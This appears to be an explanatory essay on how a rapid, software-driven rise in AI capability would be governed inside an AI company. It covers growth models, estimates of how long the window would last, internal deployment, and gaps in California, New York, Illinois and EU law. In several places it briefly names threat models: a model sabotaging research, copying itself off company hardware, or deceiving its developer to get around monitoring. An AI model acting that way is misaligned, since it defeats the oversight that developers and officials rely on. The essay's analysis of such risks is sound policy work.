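# Governance inside an AI company during a fast software-only takeoff

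## What a software-only takeoff is, and who governs inside an AI company

A software-only takeoff is a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from better algorithms and training methods while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. Researchers discuss it mostly as a possible result of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Such a takeoff would happen on the private servers of whichever company had the best research models, so that company's directors, managers and staff would be the first people able to respond. Lab-internal governance means the people, rules and powers inside an AI company that determine what its models may be used for and when work must stop.

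### From Good's argument to today's laboratories

The idea is much older than the AI industry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965), a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. In his best-known sentence, Good wrote that this machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Gizmodo printed the sentence in full, but many others leave out the condition.

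Good's argument implies that machines would design ever better machines, but not how quickly. A machine that can design its successor might still need ten years to do it, if each improvement is harder to find than the last or if each one needs a new factory. The window that matters for a company is the time between AI taking over most of its AI research and the arrival of systems far beyond human ability. Growth models give very different estimates of its length.

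Good also began with a machine that already surpassed every human. The modern version starts with less capable systems and relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train better successors, which then do the same. Fortune, in *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), reported that some companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into the next model, while others use it only for a fully autonomous process. In the loose sense, it has gone on for years, since programmers have used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses the strict sense and states that it has not reached that point. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase is, which is a fair question as long as people choose the goals.

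The automation of AI research is a matter of degree, and the degree is already high. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Fortune reported that by September Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning it could finish most of a task from a high-level prompt with humans supervising. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" the same month, on schedule. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) had recorded the company's goals of an intern by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028.

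Models' judgment about what to try next has lagged behind. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, with access to how each session ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

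### Why software can outrun factories

A company can build a better model by increasing its computing power (C) or the efficiency of its algorithms (A). Capability depends roughly on the product, A × C, so a training method that reaches the same result with half the computation helps as much as doubling the number of chips. In a software-only takeoff, nearly all the growth comes from A.

Raising C requires chip factories, which take years to build and equip, and power plants, which can take as long. Better algorithms do little to speed up this construction. Raising A requires a change to some code, and every machine in the company can run the new version the same day. The researchers are also software, so a company can add more of them by running more copies on chips it already owns.

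One of Anthropic's recurring tests shows this on a small scale. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks, so the gain comes entirely from rewriting code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the 52-fold figure should not be taken as the speed-up of real training.

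The main objection to a software-only takeoff is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, the AI researchers, their experiments and the paying customers all have to share it. Research is also subject to Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the speedup of the whole. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged, research as a whole goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. Even if the 80% took no time at all, research would go only 5 times as fast.

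Anthropic has already met this limit, and the slow part was human code review. This matters a lot for governance because when human review slows a company down, the obvious way to go faster is to review less.

### Internal deployment

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that powerful AI can harm the public before it is released. It said that thieves could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it in secret, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself off the company's hardware. Testing just before release is enough for most products, because the main danger is to the buyer, but it comes too late for these three risks.

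METR added that a company can end the risks of public access by withdrawing the model, and the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but once it has trained a model, the files exist and somebody can steal them. METR still thought testing before release was probably necessary. It also wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, monitor that use, disclose how they make decisions about it, and protect whistleblowers much better.

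Internal deployment here means use of an AI model inside the company that made it, whether or not outsiders can also use it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, count only systems available exclusively to the developer. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, look instead at the work the model does, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. A definition that includes models available to customers seems more useful, because a model that edits the company's training code can still damage that code after its public release.

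AI companies use their models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Mythos Preview. Internal systems also have wider permissions. According to Kwon and Casper, a public chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers, while an internal research system may write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Staff sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

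Internal models also get less outside scrutiny. Outsiders learn only what the company decides to publish about them, whereas a released model draws complaints, press coverage and academic studies whether the company likes it or not. Kwon and Casper observe that the models a company uses for research this year shape what everyone else gets next year.

### Who can decide what

The board of directors has the most power. It can replace the chief executive, change the safety policy or order a halt. But it also has the least contact with the work. Boards usually meet a few times a year, and most of what they know about a new model comes from managers.

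A safety team is much closer. It chooses the tests, runs them and judges what the results mean, but this work doesn't give it the power to block a model. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the company's safety policy, makes the final decision about risk. A safety team can hold up a model by itself only if it has standing authority, which is power granted in advance to act in a defined case without new approval.

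Rules for internal use settle who may use a model, for which tasks, and how much of its work a human must check. Charnock and colleagues give examples of what a company might prohibit: putting code into production without a human, changing the model's own weights (the numbers that training produces), or getting access to the computing clusters. A rule can include a trigger, which is a measured level, fixed in advance, that brings stricter rules or a named decision into effect. Rules shorten reaction time, the time an institution needs to notice something, decide and act, because someone has already made the decision. But they cover only the situations that the people who wrote them thought of.

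Employees have little formal power over any of this. They can refuse a task, report a concern inside or outside the company, or quit. They also watch the model work every day, so they will often be the first to notice a problem.

Outsiders usually cannot tell who made a particular decision. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that laboratories publish a register of decisions for every release, which they could do without anyone's permission. A register tied to releases would still miss the decision to start using a model internally, which may matter more than the release decision in a fast takeoff.

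### One model, from training to first use

Anthropic saw early signs during the training of Mythos Preview that the model would have very strong general abilities, according to its system card, the technical document that goes with a new model. At this stage, only the people running the training and the safety staff who test intermediate versions can raise an alarm. Managers can then choose whether to act on it.

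Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, a check on whether a model behaves as its makers intend, before it opened an early version of a model to widespread internal use. It was the first time the company had done this, and it did so because it worried that the model might damage its infrastructure. Until the review was over, Anthropic kept the model out of the agentic tools through which it could act on company systems. A written rule could have required such a review, set its length and specified who could extend it. A board could have asked to hear the result before widespread internal use began, but it would have needed to ask well ahead, since one day is very short notice for directors.

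The model passed, and staff began using it on February 24, 2026. The rules for internal use then governed what it could access, and the employees working with it became the main source of information about its behaviour. Anthropic found some of the problems in its safety processes only after using the model internally. This is a good argument for attentive staff, but it also means that part of the testing took place on live systems, which is slightly uncomfortable.

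The public heard about the model on April 7. Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic made this decision about release six weeks after its decision about internal use. During those weeks, no published risk report (a company's written case that its current models and practices are acceptably safe) covered the model. The most capable model in Anthropic's latest report at the time was the older Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic published its assessment of the new model, it judged the risk from misaligned behaviour to be very low, though higher than for earlier models.

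### The claim in four premises

The case for relying on a company's own institutions needs four things to be true.

1. The takeoff happens. It may not: Anthropic allows that research judgment might not come from more scale, or that chips and electricity might be the real limit, though it thinks a stall unlikely.

2. It happens in one company. That company needs a lead, meaning how far ahead of its nearest rival it is, in months of development, and the lead has to last. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, which would help preserve a lead. Against this, good ideas travel. When METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), described its findings, Anthropic removed details that it said could accelerate other developers, so it apparently thinks rivals could put them to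 use.

3. It is quick. The measure is the progress multiple, how many times faster AI capability is improving than in a stated earlier period. By METR's estimate, Salvaggio reports, Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in the past year by as much as would earlier have taken two, a multiple of about 2. At that rate six weeks of internal use contain three months of progress at the old pace. At a multiple of 20 they would contain more than two years. Some economic models do predict many years of progress squeezed into months, according to METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, but a multiple of 2 is a long way from that.

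4. Outsiders cannot act in time. Laws in California and New York ask for summaries of internal risks about every three months, and a short takeoff could fit between two of them. METR got unusually deep access to Anthropic and still could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. This premise could weaken, however. Anthropic, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

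These premises are connected, and speed matters most because a faster takeoff gives rivals less time to copy it and officials less time to learn of it. A takeoff spread over several years would give legislatures, regulators and competitors time to respond, and the company's internal arrangements would be one safeguard among several. If all four premises hold, the only safeguards left are the company's board, safety team, rules and staff, whether or not anyone has prepared them for that role.

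## How long the window would last

Anyone preparing a company for a software-only takeoff has to choose how long a takeoff to plan for. A board that meets every three months could follow a takeoff that lasts four years, but it might meet only once or twice during one that lasts five months. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so estimates of its length come from economic models of research and a few years of data on AI progress.

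### The growth model

The standard model comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones on how new ideas drive economic growth. For AI software it is:

growth rate of S = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

S is the level of software, or how much a company gets out of each chip. If S doubles, the company can reach the same results with half the computation. R is research effort, which includes the work of people and AI systems and the experiments they run. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. With λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. With λ = 0.5, it raises the rate by only about 40%, because researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the rate of progress from the same effort by about 30%. The constant k sets the scale.

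While humans do the research, R grows only if the company hires people or buys chips. Once AI does the research on fixed chips, R rises with S, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Putting S in place of R gives:

growth rate of S = k · S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each doubling of S comes sooner than the last. If they are equal, S doubles at a steady pace. If λ is smaller, S keeps growing but each doubling takes longer. Many papers use the ratio r = λ/β instead, and r above 1 means the same thing as λ−β above 0.

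Suppose the first doubling takes two months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the one before it.

| λ−β | First three doublings | Tenth doubling alone | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.3 months | 17 days | about 12 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 2 months | 20 months |
| −0.2 | 6.9 months | 7 months | about 40 months |

Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient. How many ordinary years of progress this represents depends on how fast software was improving before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from a 1.5-fold gain a year, for the main phase of training at small scale, to a tenfold gain a year for the whole process. Ten doublings would have taken about 17 years at the lowest rate, three at the highest, and a little over six at the threefold rate used in the paper's own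 calculation.

The paths are hard to tell apart early on. After three doublings, when the software is already eight times as efficient, the fastest path in the table is less than two months ahead of the slowest. A company could be half a year into a takeoff without knowing whether it had six months left or nearly three years.

The totals are also proportional to the length of the first doubling, so if it takes six months instead of two, every total triples, and even the accelerating path lasts about three years. The model breaks down if it runs long enough. With λ−β = 0.2 and a two-month first doubling, S becomes infinite after about 15 months. That is impossible, so some limit missing from the equation must slow growth before then.

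### Estimates of the parameters

Much of the work on these numbers comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how much AI algorithms had improved for each increase in research effort. They concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

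Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, estimated how much progress such an explosion would produce. They ran a growth model many times with different values for the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software. They estimated a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years of progress would happen in that time.

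The limits on how far software can improve are the weakest part of this estimate. Davidson interviewed people about how far software could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then had reviewers check the results. Readers objected that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulated range. Davidson agreed, and said very dramatic outcomes deserved more probability. By Davidson's own reasoning, then, the 20% is probably a bit low.

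*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, presents preliminary evidence that AI could compress years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of the argument, according to GovAI's summary, is that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

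According to Dong Jing's report on the paper for the news site Wallstreetcn, historical data from three areas of AI research put the central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9. According to the same report, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI fully automates the research and r stays in that range. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

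These values of r can be used in the worked example if λ is 1, meaning that extra researchers do not get in each other's way. With an r of 1.2, λ−β is about 0.17 and the ten doublings take nearly 13 months. With an r of 1.9, λ−β is about 0.47 and they take 7 months. If λ is lower, the doublings take longer in both cases. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell makes the related argument that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

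Cunningham and colleagues reach a more cautious result. They ask what it would take for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or chips, and they multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research, which is the same as r. Software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so they set it at 1.
2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. Nobody has measured this properly.
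3. How much capability rises when software improves. They put this at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores only one point more than Opus 4.7.

For the current figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Sonnet was released in February 2025, the evidence that AI helped programmers at all was still weak. Staff at Anthropic later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so the true gain per point should be lower than 9%. They conclude that the feedback isn't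 yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

The comparison of 9% with 15% is less reassuring than it looks, because the threshold depends on the return to research, r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. If r is 1.9, the top of Chan and colleagues' range, the threshold is about 8%. But research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than progress, the return is lower than it appears.

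Cunningham and Whitfill both worked on the paper, and in METR's note of the same name (2026) they describe the calibration as very loose. They say the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress. They also list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

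### Experiments need chips

All of this assumes that research effort rises in step with software, and the shortage of chips for experiments is the best reason to doubt that. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research effort is R = 2 / (1/L + 1/E), where L is labour and E is computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. If E stays at 1, even an infinite number of AI researchers would only double R. But if labour can easily replace experiments, R keeps rising as L does, and the takeoff continues.

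Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out how easily labour can replace computing. They fitted two versions of a production function, an equation that relates inputs to output, to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could easily replace computing in the baseline version, but hardly at all in the version that allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. The conclusion therefore depends on what counts as an experiment.

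The usual reply is that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a training method needs half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many tests of a given size. Better researchers can also learn more from small experiments and abandon bad ones sooner. I find this convincing for small experiments, but a company that has to test each idea on a model close to full size benefits much less, because full-size models keep growing.

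In one experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored them by how much of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a properly trained strong model they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

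There is also some evidence that algorithms improve mainly because companies keep building bigger models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, found that past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until the company has enough chips to use it, and progress with a fixed number of chips would stall. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their employers wanted large runs. A company short of chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that suit smaller ones.

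Companies could answer part of this question themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Any company could run that survey in a week and learn more about its own window than it would from most published estimates.

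In practice, the number of chips will not be completely fixed. The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, so a company might have three times as many chips at the end of a one-year takeoff as at the start. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* treats better chip designs and more chip production as feedback loops alongside software. These loops are slower and depend on factories, suppliers and building sites. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition could delay a takeoff that needed new chips, but would do little to delay one that ran on chips the company already had.

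### Slow steps, judgment and harder ideas

Amdahl's law, by which the slowest step limits the whole, applies to the software as well as to the research process. Suppose a training run has two parts that each use half of the computation, and AI makes one part 100 times as efficient but cannot improve the other. The run becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI cannot improve takes up nearly all the computation. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical power, for example, can get at most twice as fast.

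The slow steps in research are a good argument against an endless takeoff, but a weaker argument against a short and dangerous one. If AI automates 99% of the work and the remaining 1% takes as long as before, research can still go up to 100 times as fast. A company can also speed up the slow steps, for instance by handing code review to AI.

Research judgment may be the last part of AI R&D to be automated. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. It picks the low ones so quickly that the orchard's owner might expect the harvest to end soon, but the high ones remain. By this account, agents find a burst of easy improvements and then slow down. The takeoff could also be real but uneven, with AI getting much better at work that is easy to check, such as code and mathematics, while staying mediocre at choosing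 research directions.

Anthropic replies that most progress is incremental. Big ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Its tests also suggest that models' judgment is improving. In the comparison of next steps at moments when researchers had chosen badly, the best model scored 51% in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 64% five months later.

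The claim that ideas get harder to find has the most historical support. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that research productivity has fallen in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress takes more and more researchers. This is largely undisputed, and β represents it in the model. The disagreement is about whether research effort can grow fast enough to compensate. AI differs from farming here because better AI software itself supplies more researchers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise distinguishes work from time, since each improvement can need more work than the last and still arrive sooner if the amount of work done each month grows enough.

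### Current forecasts

Forecasters disagree partly because they interpret the same facts differently. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how some observers see today's AI-assisted research as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as ordinary tool use, like the move from paper to spreadsheets.

Published forecasts also differ a lot:

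- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.
- Chan and colleagues think that AI could automate most complex research projects lasting months within two years, according to Jeong Seung-pil of iNews24.
- Thomas Kwa's simple model, in METR's *Notes*, predicted in February 2026 that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.
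- In METR's 2025 pilot study, experts gave a median 20% chance, and skilled general forecasters 8%, that effective compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

Most of these forecasts are about when the window opens, and a late opening does not imply a long window. Somebody could accept Kwa's date of about 2032 and still expect the takeoff to last six months. A late start could even make the takeoff faster, because the company would have far more chips to run its AI researchers on.

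About a year seems a sensible central case for planning. Most estimates of r are at or a little above 1, which gives seven to twenty months in the worked example. Bottlenecks would lengthen the window, and the growing supply of chips would shorten it. But a window of a few months is too plausible to dismiss, and so is one of several years if the takeoff fades after a short burst.

### One company or several

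Several companies could go through a fast takeoff at the same time, and at the moment several are moving together. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes all the major American laboratories as automating large parts of their research, and predicts that the effective workforce of each will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take staff days. Google says that AI contributes to nearly all of its coding, technical design and research ideas.

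GovAI warns that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones. In the growth model, whether this happens depends on λ−β. Suppose two companies follow the same path, with one always three months behind the other. With λ−β = 0.2, the leader's software is about 3 times as efficient as its rival's when the rival starts, and about 18 times as efficient when the leader finishes its tenth doubling. With λ−β = 0, the ratio stays at about 3, and with λ−β = −0.2, it shrinks to about 1.3.

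Real companies would not follow identical paths, and a rival with more chips could catch up even if it started later. Staff who change jobs take knowledge with them, researchers guess a competitor's methods from hints in its products, and spies may steal the model outright. A leader that kept its best models internal would reveal less but lose revenue that could pay for more chips.

The takeoff would therefore most likely begin with two or three companies automating their research within a few months of each other, each unsure how far the others have got. If progress then accelerates sharply, one of them could get far ahead of the others partway through the takeoff. A company setting up its safeguards should expect to have close rivals when it makes its first important decisions, even if it no longer has any by the end.

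## What governments and the public would see, and how soon

If a takeoff lasts about a year, a government has to learn of it in the first few months to have much time to respond. It also needs the power to act. American state laws now cover models that a company uses only internally, and European law may too, but these laws mostly require reports.

### American law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

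Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), to deploy a model means to make it available to a third party. A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, so it can keep a model to itself without publishing one. It still has some duties that cover internal use:

- It must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
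- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself.
- It must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The statute defines an incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if someone is killed or hurt as a result. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Rapid progress is neither an incident nor a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as the risk of a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.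 A company could therefore reach a progress multiple of 10 and send in a truthful summary that leaves it out.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Nobody gets the power to order a company to stop using a model. But the attorney general can pursue a company for breaking its own framework, so a promise about internal use becomes enforceable once the company publishes it. This is useful, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep promises vague.

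New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has nearly the same definitions as California's and requires the same quarterly summary, but it is stricter in places. Companies send the summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and need its agreement to use a different schedule. They must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. The office may also share the summaries with other parts of government, whereas California's text allows this only for incident reports and employees' reports.

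New York also requires registration. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years.

Illinois has a similar law, signed on July 6, 2026, that also takes effect on January 1, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A summary on the legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists periodic reports on internal use. The law's main addition is a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later. A takeoff that began early in 2027 could be over before the first audit.

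The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would create federal oversight of the most advanced AI. It would also override the three state laws, as the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. According to the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a company's framework would have to cover internal-use decisions, among other things, and officials would have 180 days to write each of three sets of detailed rules.

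In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different bill, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. If that power applied only to releases, the government could not use it against a model that a company never released.

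*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. SB 53 yields to federal law by its own terms, so a federal statute with weak rules on internal use could leave officials knowing less than they do now.

### European law

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally, and sets out the arguments on both sides. These depend partly on the difference between a model and a system, which is a model together with the tools and software that let it do work.

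The EU AI Act arguably covers AI that a company uses only internally. It applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, and Article 3(11) defines this to include supply "for own use". A research assistant that a company builds for its own staff seems to fit. The argument is harder to make for general-purpose models, because the Act mentions them only in connection with placing them on the market. But under Recital 97, a company that builds its model into a system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models, since companies nearly always connect them to tools and so build them into systems.

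The case against coverage relies on two exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes into service. A company could argue that AI research falls under these exemptions. Kwon and Casper reply that using AI to speed up work on a commercial model is product development, and that Article 2(8) may apply only before any deployment, internal or external.

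Recital 97 also helps the companies a little by excluding models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company might argue that a model that trains next year's product is inessential, though that would be hard to defend.

Geography may be the bigger difficulty. A company that runs its research models only in California, for staff in the state, has arguably put nothing into service in the EU. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU when people in the EU use their systems' output. To use that rule, regulators would have to argue that code written by an internal model in California counts as such output once the finished product goes on sale in Europe. That argument seems plausible, but a takeoff would be a bad time to have to litigate it.

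Even if the Act applies, the EU would receive little detail about an internal model. Companies can voluntarily sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code covers a model's whole life, but signatories must submit detailed reports, with test results and descriptions of capabilities, only when they place a model on the market. For an internal model, the regulator mainly gets a high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents. Signatories must first report an incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They have five days to report the theft of a model's weights, whether or not anybody was hurt.

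### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the California and New York laws and a 2025 federal bill, and found the same three gaps in all of them.

The scope of the California and New York laws is partly unclear, because both refer to the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company but neither defines the word. A dozen researchers might try a model one week and a hundred might rely on it a month later, when it might also be launching training runs, with no particular day on which extensive use began. The missing definition has limited effect, because the word appears only in the list of what a framework must describe. The duty to send quarterly summaries covers any assessment of risk from internal use, extensive or not.

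The computing threshold could cause more trouble. After software efficiency doubles ten times, a company could use about 10^23 operations, far below the threshold, to match a model that once took 10^26. The company would probably still use most of its chips on bigger models, which the laws would cover, but a small specialised research model might fall outside them.

Another gap is that companies assess systems at fixed times, but the systems change continuously. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January and then adjusts it daily throughout February, with new training, new tools and new ways of working. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company judged each change to be minor, it had nothing to disclose. One assessed system can also split into several variants that develop separately. The EU code handles this better because it ties new assessments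 to changes such as access to more tools, though the company still judges whether a change is big enough to require one.

Officials also lack information, because they learn about an internal model only what the company reports. Under the 2025 federal bill, they could request code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper note that a company could run a powerful internal system in violation of the bill for years without anyone detecting it. New York's register would identify the companies but not their internal systems. Both states ask for summaries instead of the underlying data, so officials have no independent way to check the summaries.

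Officials could easily identify the companies involved in a software-only takeoff, because everybody knows which few are at the frontier. They would have much more trouble finding out which model is doing the research, how much of the research it is doing, and how soon the next model is coming.

### Deadlines measured in progress

Legislators set these deadlines for the ordinary pace of AI progress. If progress is 10 times faster, a quarterly report covers what would previously have taken 30 months.

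| Duty | Deadline | Progress at a multiple of 2 | Progress at a multiple of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report an incident that threatens life (California, New York) | 24 hours | 2 days | 10 days |
| Report another critical incident (New York) | 72 hours | 6 days | 1 month |
| Report another critical incident (California) | 15 days | 1 month | 5 months |
| Publish a changed safety framework (California, New York) | 30 days | 2 months | 10 months |
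| Summarise internal-use assessments (California, New York) | 3 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| Independent audit (Illinois) | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |

Incident reports would still be fairly timely. Even with progress at 10 times the old pace, New York would hear of a qualifying incident after the equivalent of about a month's progress at the old pace. The routine reports, which are supposed to give warning before anything goes wrong, would be much less timely. New rules would come later still, since a 180-day rulemaking would span the equivalent of five years' progress.

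These figures assume a constant multiple, but in an accelerating takeoff most of the progress comes near the end. On the previous section's growth path, with λ−β = 0.2 and a first doubling of two months, summaries sent after three, six and nine months would describe software about 3, 12 and 79 times as efficient as at the start. The tenth doubling, to 1,024 times the starting efficiency, would finish before the fourth summary was due at twelve months. An official reading the second summary would see steady and rather impressive progress, but the tenth doubling would be complete in less than six months.

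The automation of AI research has already moved quickly relative to quarterly reporting. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude was leading rose from 1% to 26% in five months. A company reporting every three months would send one or two summaries in that time, and the law would not require either to include this figure, which Anthropic published voluntarily.

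### Whether the best systems will stay internal

Public releases would give good warning if companies released their best research models promptly, but many researchers doubt that they will. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use, out of public view. Twenty named the automation of AI research as among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

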